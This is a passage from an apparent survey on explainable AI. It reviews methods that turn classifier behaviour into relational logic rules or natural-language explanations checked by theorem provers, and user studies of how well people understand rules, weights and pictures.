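A method from the University of Bamberg starts from a picture that explains a classifier, unlike the works that Barbiero and colleagues cite as attempts at lifting. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2018) began this work in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP*, where they set out to replace LIME's linear formula with rules from Aleph. Rabold's dissertation, *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains* (2024), brings the work together and explains that this first study had no trained classifier. A program both drew and labelled stylised ancient graves, so the experiment tested only the rule learner.

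In the harder version, each grave contained a row of five stones. A grave dated from the Iron Age if three neighbouring stones increased in size from left to right. Aleph received the grave to be explained, nine other Iron Age graves and ten Viking graves. As in LIME, similar examples counted for more. If *d*(*e*) is the distance between example *e* and the grave being explained, the search minimised this cost:

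$$\mathrm{cost}(R)=\sum_{e\in N_R}\frac{1}{(1+d(e))^2}-\sum_{e\in P_R}\frac{1}{(1+d(e))^2}$$

*N*_R and *P*_R are the negative and positive examples that rule *R* covers. Aleph found two rules. The correct one required the second, third and fourth stones to increase in size. The other, faulty rule required only that the fourth and fifth stones both be larger than the third, in either order. In the grave being explained, the second and third stones were the same size, so the correct rule didn't apply and the explanation was the faulty rule.

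The next version, LIME-Aleph, explained real classifiers. Its pictures were grids of 8 by 8 tiles, with a few blue, green and cyan blocks on a red background. The method has five steps:

1. LIME gives each tile a weight, and the program keeps the *k* tiles with the largest weights, positive or negative.
2. The program names each tile's colour and records spatial relations such as *left_of* and *on*.
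3. For each relation, it makes a new picture in which the two tiles have changed places.
4. The classifier labels the new pictures.
5. Aleph learns a rule from the labelled pictures.

LIME is therefore used only to shortlist tiles. The evidence that a relation matters comes from rearranging the tiles and rerunning the classifier. The weights don't appear in the rule.

When the class was "a green block is left of a blue block", LIME-Aleph found exactly that rule with *k* = 3, although one of the three tiles was irrelevant background. It did worse on towers, which have a blue block at the bottom and a green and a cyan block above it in either order. With *k* = 3, the rule required only that a cyan block be on top of something. With *k* = 4, it required a cyan block somewhere above a blue one. Rabold suggests reading the two rules together, but a stack with green at the bottom, blue in the middle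 and cyan on top satisfies both without being a tower. Rabold judges these rules by comparing them with the known classes and gives no fidelity figures for them.

Using ILP doesn't by itself make an explanation relational. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (2018) presents LIME-FOLD, which uses LIME to transform a table of data, then learns rules that can have exceptions. LIME-FOLD produced concise rules on ten standard datasets and outperformed Aleph. But each row of an ordinary table describes one object, so rules about the columns don't describe relations between objects.

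### Rules about rearranged faces

In their 2021 paper, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid drop LIME and take the image parts from inside the network. They made collages of faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth were either in their usual places or mixed up. They then trained three standard image networks to tell the two kinds apart, and each was over 99% accurate on 1,998 test images.

For each network, they then trained detectors for eyes, noses and mouths on its internal activations, using 452 images with these parts outlined. A detector marks a region of the image, and the centre of that region becomes the part's position. One part counts as above another if it is higher and not too far to the side. "Left of" works the same way, so a part diagonally up and to the left is both above and left of the other.

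Aleph learned from 100 test images, 50 from each predicted class, whose scores were closest to the boundary between the classes. For a network called VGG16, the rule was:

∀f (∃a ∃b ∃c (nose(a, f) ∧ mouth(b, f) ∧ part(c, f) ∧ above(a, b) ∧ above(c, a)) → face(f))

The rule for both VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 was that an image is a normal face if it has a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose. The rule for AlexNet required a part that is above both the nose and the mouth and to the left of the nose. On the 1,998 test images, the rules' fidelity was 99.60% for VGG16, 99.75% for ResNeXt-50 and 99.05% for AlexNet.

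These figures are among the highest for any rules copied from image networks, but the task was easy. Two identical eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill four places in only 12 ways, and one of them is correct. The rule doesn't need to mention eyes, because if the nose is above the mouth and something is above the nose, only eyes remain for the top two places. A picture with an ear above the nose would also satisfy the rule, and we can't tell from the test images how the network would classify it.

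The networks also made almost no mistakes, so any correct description of the faces would have had a fidelity of about 99%, even if Aleph had never been given the networks' answers. Because the parts always occupied the same four places, a network could have learned that noses belong in the middle of the image without comparing the nose's position with the mouth's. Aleph couldn't have found that rule because its vocabulary had relations between parts but no fixed positions. Moving a whole face to one side of the image would help distinguish the two explanations.

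*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) continues this line of work with a method called CoReX. Rabold reports that it reached a fidelity of 99.8% on test images of the same faces and similarly high values on various other image collections.

### Learning without labels

The Bamberg methods need names for the image parts before they can learn a rule. In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) try to learn rules without such names. Their system, γILP or gammaILP, uses a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then groups images with similar numbers into clusters. Membership of a cluster replaces a label such as "triangle" or "5". The system then fills the variables of many candidate conditions with images and looks up which conditions hold. It records the results as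 rows of ones and zeros, from which a small neural network learns to predict the class. The network's largest weights show which conditions belong in each rule. Training adjusts the clusters and the rules together.

One set of tests used photographs of handwritten digits. γILP received no digit labels, but it did receive relations between images, such as the fact that one digit is the successor of another. It learned complete and correct rules for "odd", "even", "less than" and "predecessor". It failed to learn complete rules for divisibility by three and by five. The correct rule for three is:

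fizz(y) ∧ succ(y, z₁) ∧ succ(z₁, z₂) ∧ succ(z₂, x) → fizz(x)

Here *fizz* means "divisible by three" and succ(y, z₁) means that z₁ comes right after y. In a version of the task with text instead of images, γILP learned that zero is divisible by three. It also learned that a number is divisible by three if it has the same predecessor as a number that is divisible by three. This second rule is true but useless, since the two numbers are the same. GPT-5 learned complete rules for all six tasks from the images, even when random strings replaced the relations' names.

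The other tests used Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of coloured circles, squares and triangles. γILP received the pictures and whether each one belonged to the pattern, but no labels or relations. Gao and colleagues trained it on 30 pictures per pattern and tested it on another 30. The table gives the percentage of test pictures classified correctly in the best of ten runs. RIPPER and C4.5 are older programs that learn propositional rules from the same kind of image clusters.

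| Pattern | γILP | RIPPER | C4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one red object | 100 | 100 | 100 | 38 |
| At least one triangle | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Two pairs | 75 | 70 | 65 | 67 |

Only the "two pairs" pattern needs relations. It requires one pair of objects with the same shape and colour, and a separate pair with the same shape but different colours. γILP beats RIPPER on this pattern by one or two pictures out of 30, and the accuracies come from the best of ten runs, so they are higher than a typical run's.

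### The name of an invented predicate

Since γILP had no relations for the Kandinsky patterns, it wrote rules with placeholders. For two pairs, one of them was:

p₁(V, R) → positive

V and R are clusters that contain triangles of different colours. To find a meaning for p₁, Gao and colleagues gave images from both clusters to a language model and asked how the two sets were related. The answer was "same shape (triangle) with different colors". A second rule, p₂(X, Y) → positive, got the same description for circles. Merging the two gave the final rule:

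same_shape_and_different_color(x, y) → positive

During training, however, the program counts p₁(V, R) as true whenever a picture contains at least one object from V and at least one from R, without comparing their shapes or colours. The learned rule is therefore propositional, equivalent to contains_V ∧ contains_R → positive, and the relation appears only when the language model describes the clusters.

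Naming the predicate also changes which pictures the rule covers. The merged rule applies to two squares of different colours, although the rules behind it were about triangles and circles. It covers every positive picture, but also some negative ones, because it omits the pair with matching colours. A correct sentence needs four different objects:

∃w ∃x ∃y ∃z (same_shape(w, x) ∧ same_color(w, x) ∧ same_shape(y, z) ∧ ¬same_color(y, z))

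Gao and colleagues found that three language models gave p₁ essentially the same meaning, and took this as evidence that the choice of language model hardly matters. The agreement suggests that people looking at those images would naturally choose the same name. But "one triangle of each colour" would also describe the two clusters, and would lead to a different rule for other shapes. Comparing the merged rule's answers with the trained network's on pictures with pairs of squares would show whether the name fits.

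### Highlighted subgraphs as concepts

Some data is inherently relational. A molecule, for example, is a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. GLGExplainer, the method from *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, turns many local explanations of a graph neural network into one formula for each class.

GLGExplainer begins with an existing tool that scores how much each edge contributed to a prediction. It drops the low-scoring edges, which leaves one or more small subgraphs. It then turns each subgraph into a list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest of a few prototypes, which it learns at the same time. Each prototype serves as a concept, and a person names it by looking at typical subgraphs. An entropy-based Logic Explained Network then learns to predict the graph network's answer from the concepts present in a graph, and provides the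 formula.

The method was tested on three datasets. The first is artificial, and its class 1 consists of graphs that contain exactly two of three shapes: a house, a grid and a wheel. The second contains 4,337 molecules, some of which cause genetic mutations. The third records who met whom in a hospital ward, and the task is to tell whether a person is a doctor or a nurse. Fidelity on test graphs was 96% for the shapes, 81% for the molecules and 85% for the hospital. *LogicXGNN* reports much lower figures for the same method.

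The artificial data provides good evidence that the formula describes the network and not just the labels. The network wrongly assigned every training graph with all three shapes to class 1, and the formula for class 1 included the same mistake. A formula learned from the true labels would have put these graphs in class 0.

The concepts are less reliable. One of the six prototypes for the artificial data collected subgraphs that already contained two shapes. Training favors concepts that predict the network's answer, and "two shapes together" is nearly the definition of class 1. The formula for mutagenic molecules reduces to a single concept, the nitro group NO₂. Chemists also associate mutations with three or more fused carbon rings, but the formula has no concept for rings, and its predictions differ from the network's on about a fifth of the molecules.

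Each concept in a GLGExplainer formula is relational, while the formula that combines the concepts is propositional. In first-order logic, the nitro group would be:

∃x ∃y ∃z (nitrogen(x) ∧ oxygen(y) ∧ oxygen(z) ∧ y ≠ z ∧ bond(x, y) ∧ bond(x, z))

The formula represents all this as one symbol, *NO2*. It can express that a graph contains a house and a grid, but not that the house is attached to the grid. It also can't distinguish one nitro group from two, because GLGExplainer records only whether a concept occurs.

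### The cost of relational rules

More variables mean many more possible rules. With *b* relations between two objects, *u* properties of single objects and *d* variables, the number of candidate conditions in γILP is:

$$N=b\,d(d-1)+u\,d-1$$

The divisibility tasks have one relation, *succ*, and two properties. With three variables there are 11 possible conditions, and any subset of them could form a rule, so there are 2,048 possible rules. The rule for three needs four variables, which give 19 conditions and about 524,000 possible rules. The rule for five needs six variables, which give 41 conditions and about 2.2 trillion possible rules. This is why γILP couldn't find those rules within its time limit.

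Aleph limits the search to facts that are true of one example, but the search is still large for pictures with many objects. A picture of four objects, with one name each and one relation per pair, has 10 facts, which form 1,024 subsets. A picture of ten objects has 55 facts and about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ subsets. Users therefore restrict a rule's length and the conditions it may contain, which can exclude the correct rule.

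Relational explanations also need a way to identify the objects in an image. LIME-Aleph relied on a regular grid, and γILP cut out every region of a Kandinsky picture that wasn't grey. Neither method would work on an ordinary photograph. The face experiment needed trained detectors and assumed exactly two eyes, one nose and one mouth per image. Missing an object harms a relational rule more than missing a label harms a propositional one, because every relation involving that object is lost too. Aleph also treats unlisted facts as false, so if a detector misses both eyes, the background knowledge implies that nothing is above the nose.

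Rabold tried to reduce the labelling work with SymMetric, a method in which a user marks eyes, ears and whiskers in only four photographs of cats. A program learns from these marks how to compare image regions, then looks for the same concepts in 16 similar photographs. Learning the comparison raised the average similarity between the best region and the concept from 0.31 to 0.35 for eyes, 0.33 to 0.34 for ears and 0.25 to 0.29 for whiskers, but these gains are smaller than the variation between photographs.

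People also choose the relations, and the right one may be missing. If a classifier responds to the distance between two blocks, Aleph might still produce an accurate rule with *left_of*, provided the blocks on the left also happen to be close. For missing concepts, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid propose starting with a much larger set, since ILP is good at discarding irrelevant ones. The same could be done with relations, but each new relation in γILP's vocabulary adds another *d*(*d* − 1) candidate conditions. With six variables, a second relation would raise the number of possible rules from 2.2 trillion to more than 10²¹.

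## Natural-language explanations and their translation into logic

English expresses relations between objects easily, and most people can read it without training. Barbiero and colleagues count it as a symbolic language, and one of the lifting attempts they cite, by Costa and colleagues, produces free-form English text. Barbiero and colleagues cite a two-page version from 2018, but a longer 2017 version explains how the system works.

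### Beer reviews as explanations

*Automatic Generation of Natural Language Explanations* (Costa, Ouyang and colleagues, 2017) aims to explain the suggestions of recommender systems, which predict what a customer will like. It trains a neural network on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where people write about beers and rate their appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall quality. The network receives a review one character at a time, along with its five ratings, and learns to predict the next character. To write a new review, it starts from five ratings and adds characters until it predicts the end of the text.

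For a given user and beer, Costa and colleagues calculate the five ratings as a weighted average:

$$R=\alpha\,R_{\text{user}}+(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{beer}}$$

*R*_user is the user's average rating across beers, and *R*_beer is the beer's average rating. The sample review with α = 1 included "i would drink this all night long", and the one with α = 0 ended with "i wouldn't recommend it".

After 20 rounds of training, ten generated reviews scored about the same as ten real ones on eight readability formulas. These formulas depend only on word and sentence length. One generated review describes a beer with "a small white head", and changing "small" to "large" would leave all eight scores the same.

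The network receives only ratings as input, so the text it generates is not based on a recommender's reasons. If a recommender suggested a beer because similar customers had bought it, the network would not receive that reason. Two of the sample reviews mention a banana flavour, which five ratings can't specify, so the network must have picked up the phrase from other people's reviews.

### Fixing the meaning of a sentence

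Even a carefully written sentence can lack a single truth condition, meaning an exact rule for when it is true. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book", which has two translations into first-order logic:

- ∀y (student(y) → ∃x (book(x) ∧ read(y, x)))
- ∃x (book(x) ∧ ∀y (student(y) → read(y, x)))

The upper formula allows each student to have read a different book, while the lower one requires a book that they all read. In a structure with two students and two books, where each student read only one book and they read different ones, the upper formula is true and the lower one is false. The English sentence doesn't settle which formula applies. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate translation.

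Translating the sentence requires choosing one of these readings, and the resulting formula is either true or false in each structure. But the translation doesn't specify the structure, so the predicate *small_head*(x) is no more precise than the English phrase until someone decides which beers it applies to.

### Explanation-Refiner and the violin

A language model can do the translating, and a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, can then test the argument. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, combined the two in a system called Explanation-Refiner. It works on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. An explanation supplies the facts that connect them. In one example:

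- Premise: "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background."
- Explanation: "A violin is an instrument."
- Hypothesis: "A woman is playing an instrument."

The translation treats the playing as an object of its own, an event *e*, with separate predicates for who plays and what they play. This style, called Neo-Davidsonian event semantics, makes it easy to keep details such as where or how something happened. The premise becomes:

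woman(x) ∧ smiling(x) ∧ violin(y) ∧ playing(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ patient(e, y) ∧ background(z) ∧ turquoise(z) ∧ in_front_of(x, z)

The explanation becomes an axiom, ∀x (violin(x) → instrument(x)), and the hypothesis is the sentence to prove:

∃e ∃x ∃y (playing(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ woman(x) ∧ patient(e, y) ∧ instrument(y))

The proof drops the parts of the premise about the smile and the background, uses the axiom to derive instrument(y) from violin(y), and concludes that suitable objects exist. The conclusion can't be proved without the axiom, because the premise is also true in a structure where nothing is an instrument.

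The full procedure is a loop:

1. The language model translates the sentences into the language of Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant.
2. Isabelle finds syntax errors, such as missing brackets, and the language model corrects them.
3. The language model plans a proof and writes out its steps.
4. Isabelle checks the steps. If they all succeed, the system accepts the explanation as logically valid.
5. If a step fails, the language model receives the error and the sentences involved, rewrites the explanation and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

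Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) give an example of a rewrite in their paper on *PEIRCE*, a software package that includes this loop. The premise describes a crying infant and the hypothesis is "A baby is unhappy". The original explanation connects crying with unhappiness, but the proof fails because nothing connects "infant" with "baby". The rewritten explanation adds that an infant is a type of baby, and the proof succeeds.

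Quan and colleagues tested Explanation-Refiner on explanations from three datasets. e-SNLI covers everyday scenes and has one explanatory sentence per problem. QASC and WorldTree contain science questions, and WorldTree explanations have up to 16 sentences. With GPT-4 as the language model, the share of explanations that passed the proof rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree.

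A proof can fail even when the explanation is valid, because the translation or the proof plan may be wrong. When GPT-4 replaced a weaker model, Llama 2, for the translation step only, the success rate on e-SNLI rose from 7% to 65%, so many of the earlier failures must have come from the translation.

People also checked the rewritten explanations for factual errors. They found none in e-SNLI or WorldTree, but about 2% of the QASC explanations contained one, such as the statement that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false because snakes are tetrapods and have none. A few WorldTree explanations just restated the premise and hypothesis, which makes an argument valid without explaining anything.

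### Later systems and errors that proofs miss

In Faithful-Refiner, a 2025 successor, the language model analyses each sentence's grammar before translating it, and the program breaks a difficult proof into smaller steps to find where it fails. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, compared the two systems on 100 problems from each collection. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed within ten rounds.

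| System | Language model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner | GPT-4o | 71 | 26 | 13 |
| Faithful-Refiner | GPT-4o | 89 | 79 | 56 |
| Explanation-Refiner | DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 38 | 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner | DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 90 | 73 |

The improvement is large, but the older system did worse in this comparison than it had in 2024 with GPT-4. The gain on e-SNLI is 26 percentage points in this comparison, but only 11 when measured against the 2024 results.

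Faithful-Refiner also checks for translation errors that make a proof too easy. Contradictory axioms imply everything, so the program uses Isabelle to try to prove "False" and has the axioms rewritten if the proof succeeds. Another error it checks for is a quantifier that is too broad, as in "all animals are mammals". Such an axiom can only make a proof easier, because it implies more than a correct one would.

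When Quan and colleagues removed the quantifier check, the share of successful proofs with DeepSeek-V3 changed by at most three percentage points, but people who inspected the translations found quantifier errors 6 to 10 percentage points more often. A higher proof rate therefore doesn't show that the translations are better.

To evaluate the translations automatically, they translated the formulas back into English and measured their similarity to the original sentences. The average similarity on e-SNLI rose from 0.67 to 0.79, where 1 is the maximum. But similar sentences can have opposite meanings, for example when they differ only by the word "not".

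In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) measured whether translations preserved meaning separately from whether a proof assistant accepted them. The proof assistant Isabelle accepted 99.7% of their system's e-SNLI translations, but only 63.3% were both accepted and judged faithful to the source by a language model. Acceptance may be a weak standard here. For Lean, another proof assistant, they instructed the language model to replace proofs with a placeholder, so acceptance required only a well-formed statement.

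The judge was also unreliable on e-SNLI, where it agreed with human annotators about 70% of the time. In one case, a rewrite added the premise that someone was human, which the source didn't contain, and the check that compares statements with their sources missed it. Still, when Xu and colleagues removed that check, the share of problems with a wrong translation that passed every remaining check rose from 10.7% to 28.0%.

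Clark and Katz's FOL-Proof checks translations without using a language model to judge them. A hand-written grammar of English produces the possible readings of a sentence, and a fixed program turns each reading into a formula. A solver tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these formulas, meaning that the two are true in exactly the same structures. FOL-Proof rejects a formula only after ruling out every possible reading, and gives no verdict if it can't finish the search or handle the sentence's grammar.

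When FOL-Proof did give a verdict, it was almost always right. Its feedback also raised the rate at which the language model repaired faulty translations from 4.8% to 22.8%, and adding the closest correct reading raised it to 62.6%. However, FOL-Proof accepts both formulas for "Every student read a book", so it can confirm that a formula is a possible reading but not that it is the one the writer intended. Its logic also has no equality sign, so it can't express "two different oxygen atoms".

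Some of the same researchers have used Isabelle in a word game where five players receive the same secret word and a sixth, the spy, receives a different one. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had players use Isabelle to test whether others' clues fit the word they themselves had received. On average, spies won 17% of games with this tool and roughly 14% without it. These win rates don't measure whether the translated clues kept their meaning.

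### Asking an image classifier for a formal explanation

In these experiments, the explanations were about texts. A multimodal language model can also classify a photograph and write its own explanation, which it can put into a formal language on request. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tested four such models on photographs of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. In each run, a model saw one or five labelled examples from each of two to four classes and then classified a new photograph. The researchers asked for five kinds of answer:

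- The class label alone
- The label and an explanation in ordinary English
- The label and a list of visible features
- The label, a list of features and IF-THEN rules drawn from the examples
- The label and axioms in description logic

The last format separates general axioms about the classes from facts about the new photograph. For the grosbeak, an axiom might be ∃hasVisualFeature.RedBreastPatch ⊑ Grosbeak, which means:

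∀x (∃y (hasVisualFeature(x, y) ∧ RedBreastPatch(y)) → Grosbeak(x))

A fact that this photograph has a red breast patch would then imply that it shows a grosbeak.

GPT-5 mini, another language model, graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Three researchers graded a sample of 192 explanations, and their average grades correlated above 0.60 with GPT-5 mini's on six of the qualities. The table gives the average accuracy over the four models, in percent, and the grades for four of the qualities.

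| Format | Accuracy | Covers what is visible | Separates the classes | Coherent | Free of invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 93.8 | – | – | – | – |
| English | 93.6 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 4.84 | 4.46 |
| Features | 93.1 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 4.89 | 4.81 |
| IF-THEN rules | 92.3 | 3.70 | 3.91 | 4.72 | 4.77 |
| Axioms | 90.1 | 2.31 | 3.10 | 2.97 | 4.40 |

Average accuracy falls with each more formal format, mostly because of Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest of the four models by total size. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% with labels alone to 83.0% with axioms. The average for the other three fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%. One of them, LLaMA 4 Scout, did slightly better with axioms, so stronger models might not lose any accuracy.

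The loss of quality is clearer in the axioms' grades, which were low for covering what was visible and for coherence, although the axioms contained few invented details. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that the models copy the form of description logic but don't include features that separate the classes. They suspect that the models had little training in writing such axioms. Moderate structure did not cause this loss, since the IF-THEN rules got the best grades for covering what was visible and for separating the classes.

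When an explanation named features that separate the classes, the model's answer was more often correct. This doesn't show that the models used those features, and none of the nine grades measures fidelity. A model that recognises a flower can also recall what that flower usually looks like, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues saw a model name the right species while giving the wrong number of petals.

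Asking a model for an explanation can also change its answer. Qwen's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when it had to write axioms, so it must have classified some photographs differently. Its axioms for those photographs can't explain the labels it gives when it isn't asked for an explanation.

### Meaning, validity and the classifier's reasons

A translated explanation of a classifier needs three separate checks, and a prover can do only one of them:

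| Question | Example of a failure | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formula preserve the sentence's meaning? | "Some" becomes "every" | Compare the formula with the sentence's possible readings |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Nothing connects "infant" with "baby" | Run a prover |
| Does the sentence describe what the classifier did? | It names the ears, but the classifier used the snow | Change the photograph and run the classifier again |

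Suppose the classifier that learned to recognise wolves by snow labels a husky "wolf", and a language model explains: "Every animal with pointed ears is a wolf, and this animal has pointed ears." With *a* for the animal, the translation is:

∀x (pointed_ears(x) → wolf(x)) ∧ pointed_ears(a)

The formula preserves the meaning, and wolf(a) follows from it. But the general statement is false, since huskies have pointed ears too. The classifier also didn't use the ears. Replacing the snow with grass would reveal this, but no proof from these two statements could.

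Explanation-Refiner explains why one sentence follows from another, not why a classifier judged that it does. Using its loop to explain a classifier could make the explanation less accurate. Suppose a classifier judged that the crying infant implies an unhappy baby only because "crying" and "unhappy" often appeared together in its training data. An accurate explanation would mention that association, and the proof would fail because the association doesn't imply the conclusion. The loop would then rewrite the explanation until it contained a valid argument about infants and babies that the classifier had never used.

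## Whether people understand logical explanations better

Barbiero and colleagues recommend lifting because they believe symbolic sentences convey meaning better than pictures do. They regard user studies as tests of displays rather than of expressive power. This distinction is useful because redesigning a display can't add a relation that its symbols can't express. However, the claim that symbolic sentences convey meaning better is about what readers understand, so it needs evidence from readers.

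The format of an explanation can affect how well people understand it, even when the content is the same. Huysmans and colleagues' *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared three formats that can express the same classifications. Inexperienced users answered questions more accurately, faster and more confidently with the tables, and found them easiest to use. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the answer for each, much like a truth table. In Barbiero and colleagues' example about planes, the truth function is the semantic explanation and the formula is the syntactic one, so this result slightly favours semantic explanations.

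### Felt and measured understanding

People can feel that they understand a classifier without being able to predict its answers. Researchers measure the feeling with rating scales, and they measure understanding by asking people to predict the classifier's answers or work out what would change them.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested something close to literal lifting into English. A multimodal language model wrote a text for each of several explanations, including heat maps and LIME charts. In seven scenarios, 128 people rated explanations with and without the text. The text raised their self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such explanations gained the most.

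Truss and colleagues didn't measure whether participants understood the classifiers better. Fluent text that described the picture incorrectly might also have raised the ratings. Participants still had the picture when they received the text, so the experiment supports using text alongside pictures but not in place of them.

In a pilot study in *LIMEtree* (2020), participants saw the same six predictions about objects in an image explained both by six LIME explanations, each giving weights to three image segments, and by one small decision tree. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, yet all of them rated the LIME explanations easy or very easy to use. This is direct evidence for a logical format, although the tree also had the advantage of putting all six predictions in one place.

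People can also make better decisions with an explanation they find harder to understand. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, and others saw an AI's prediction, either alone or with an explanation based on similar examples, feature weights, a rule or a counterfactual. Participants found the counterfactuals less understandable but made more accurate decisions with them. When the AI was right, counterfactuals also led people to follow it more often and reduced their mental effort. Feature weights did not improve accuracy over the other conditions.

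### Reading and checking rules

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan and colleagues studied what makes rules slow to read. Participants used sets of rules for tasks such as checking whether a recommendation followed from them. Each extra line added three to four seconds to the response time, and each new term introduced by the explanation added five to eight. For example, a set of bird rules might define "patched" as "multicoloured breast and no solid belly" and then use that word in other rules. Participants answered 12 to 15 seconds faster and were more satisfied when the rules contained the full condition instead of a separately defined term.

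A later version by Lage and colleagues, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), reports that new terms could add about 20 seconds overall and longer explanations about 10. Repeating a term had no statistically significant effect on speed. In the earlier version, more complex rules mainly slowed people down and had little effect on their accuracy.

These results suggest that a shorter sentence isn't always a better lift, because inventing a predicate can shorten a formula but make it slower to read. Familiar words such as "breast" probably don't slow down a birdwatcher, who already knows what they mean.

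Accuracy was a much bigger problem when Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check plans against formal specifications. Each person judged 30 cases, each showing the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a specification in signal temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it.

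On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, while guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of format, although participants preferred the English text. People more familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.28. But the 13 participants who knew these methods best were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

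Participants usually recognised specifications that guaranteed a win but usually failed to notice when a specification allowed a loss, even when it was written in logic. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking after finding one winning plan. If so, they checked whether some plan wins, when the question was whether every plan wins.

Rules about birds should be easier to understand than these specifications, which contained 17 to 49 symbols and described movement over time. But people make mistakes with simpler formulas too. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students taking a course on formal specification interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time. They also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than the authors.

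### Predicting a classifier from rules or weights

The user study in the Anchors paper is early evidence in favour of rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin asked 26 students to predict a classifier's answers to new inputs after seeing anchors, LIME's weights or no explanation. Their predictions were more precise with anchors and took less effort. The students could answer "I don't know", which suits anchors because each rule specifies the inputs it covers. But someone who answers only the easy cases can be precise without understanding the classifier well. In a broader study in 2020, Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped people predict a classifier's answers more than rules did.

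Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, suspected that the better format depends on the data and the task. They trained one neural network to judge wine quality and another to judge whether mushrooms were edible, each from six features. Their 340 participants received a small decision tree, the weights of a linear formula or a mixture of the two. Each person predicted the network's answer 40 times, sometimes with the explanation visible and sometimes from memory. The trees and the linear formulas both matched the networks on 90% of the cases used, so differences in overall fidelity can't account for the results.

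For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. The mushroom data had more nonlinear patterns, which suit a tree, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree. For wine, people working from memory predicted 72.3% correctly with the weights and 63.9% with the tree. Hiding the tree significantly lowered accuracy on both datasets, but hiding the weights did not. In interviews with 24 students before the main experiment, one student recalled a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72. A rule may therefore work well for people who can see it but poorly for those who have to remember it.

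Anyone who applied the tree perfectly would have scored 90%. Participants who could see the tree scored 78.7% for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine, so much of the shortfall must come from people misreading the tree or not following it. These results may be optimistic, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how to read the displays.

Participants also had to change one feature to reverse the network's answer. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. A computer simulation of the participants' reasoning suggested that the tree's thresholds were in the wrong places, so crossing one often didn't change the network's answer. An explanation that matches most of a classifier's answers can therefore still be a poor guide to changing them. Ana had the same problem with LORE's counterfactual rule, which wrongly implied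 that losing her house would lead to a refusal.

### Predicting an image classifier from pictures

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 465 people could predict a classifier's answers for photographs of three pairs of similar animals. Participants first studied photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, explanations. They then predicted its answers for new photographs without explanations. One group saw saliency maps, a simple kind of heat map. Other groups saw image regions chosen by ACE, by a similar method called CRAFT or by VisionLogic. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over three sessions.

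| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Saliency map | 63.0 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| ACE | 68.7 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| CRAFT | 60.5 | 89.4 | 78.5 |
| VisionLogic | 85.3 | 98.1 | 83.8 |

VisionLogic picks internal features that are enough to reproduce the classifier's prediction and uses a threshold to turn each one into a true-or-false predicate. It then blurs parts of the photograph until the predicate becomes false, and highlights the regions responsible. For huskies and wolves, the group that saw these regions did significantly better than every other group. For otters and beavers, that group did significantly better than the ACE and CRAFT groups. No method helped with the foxes.

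These results are good evidence that pictures help, because participants never read a formula or the name of a predicate. The logic only helped choose which regions to highlight. Geng and colleagues didn't test a written rule on the same photographs, so we don't know whether adding words would have helped further.

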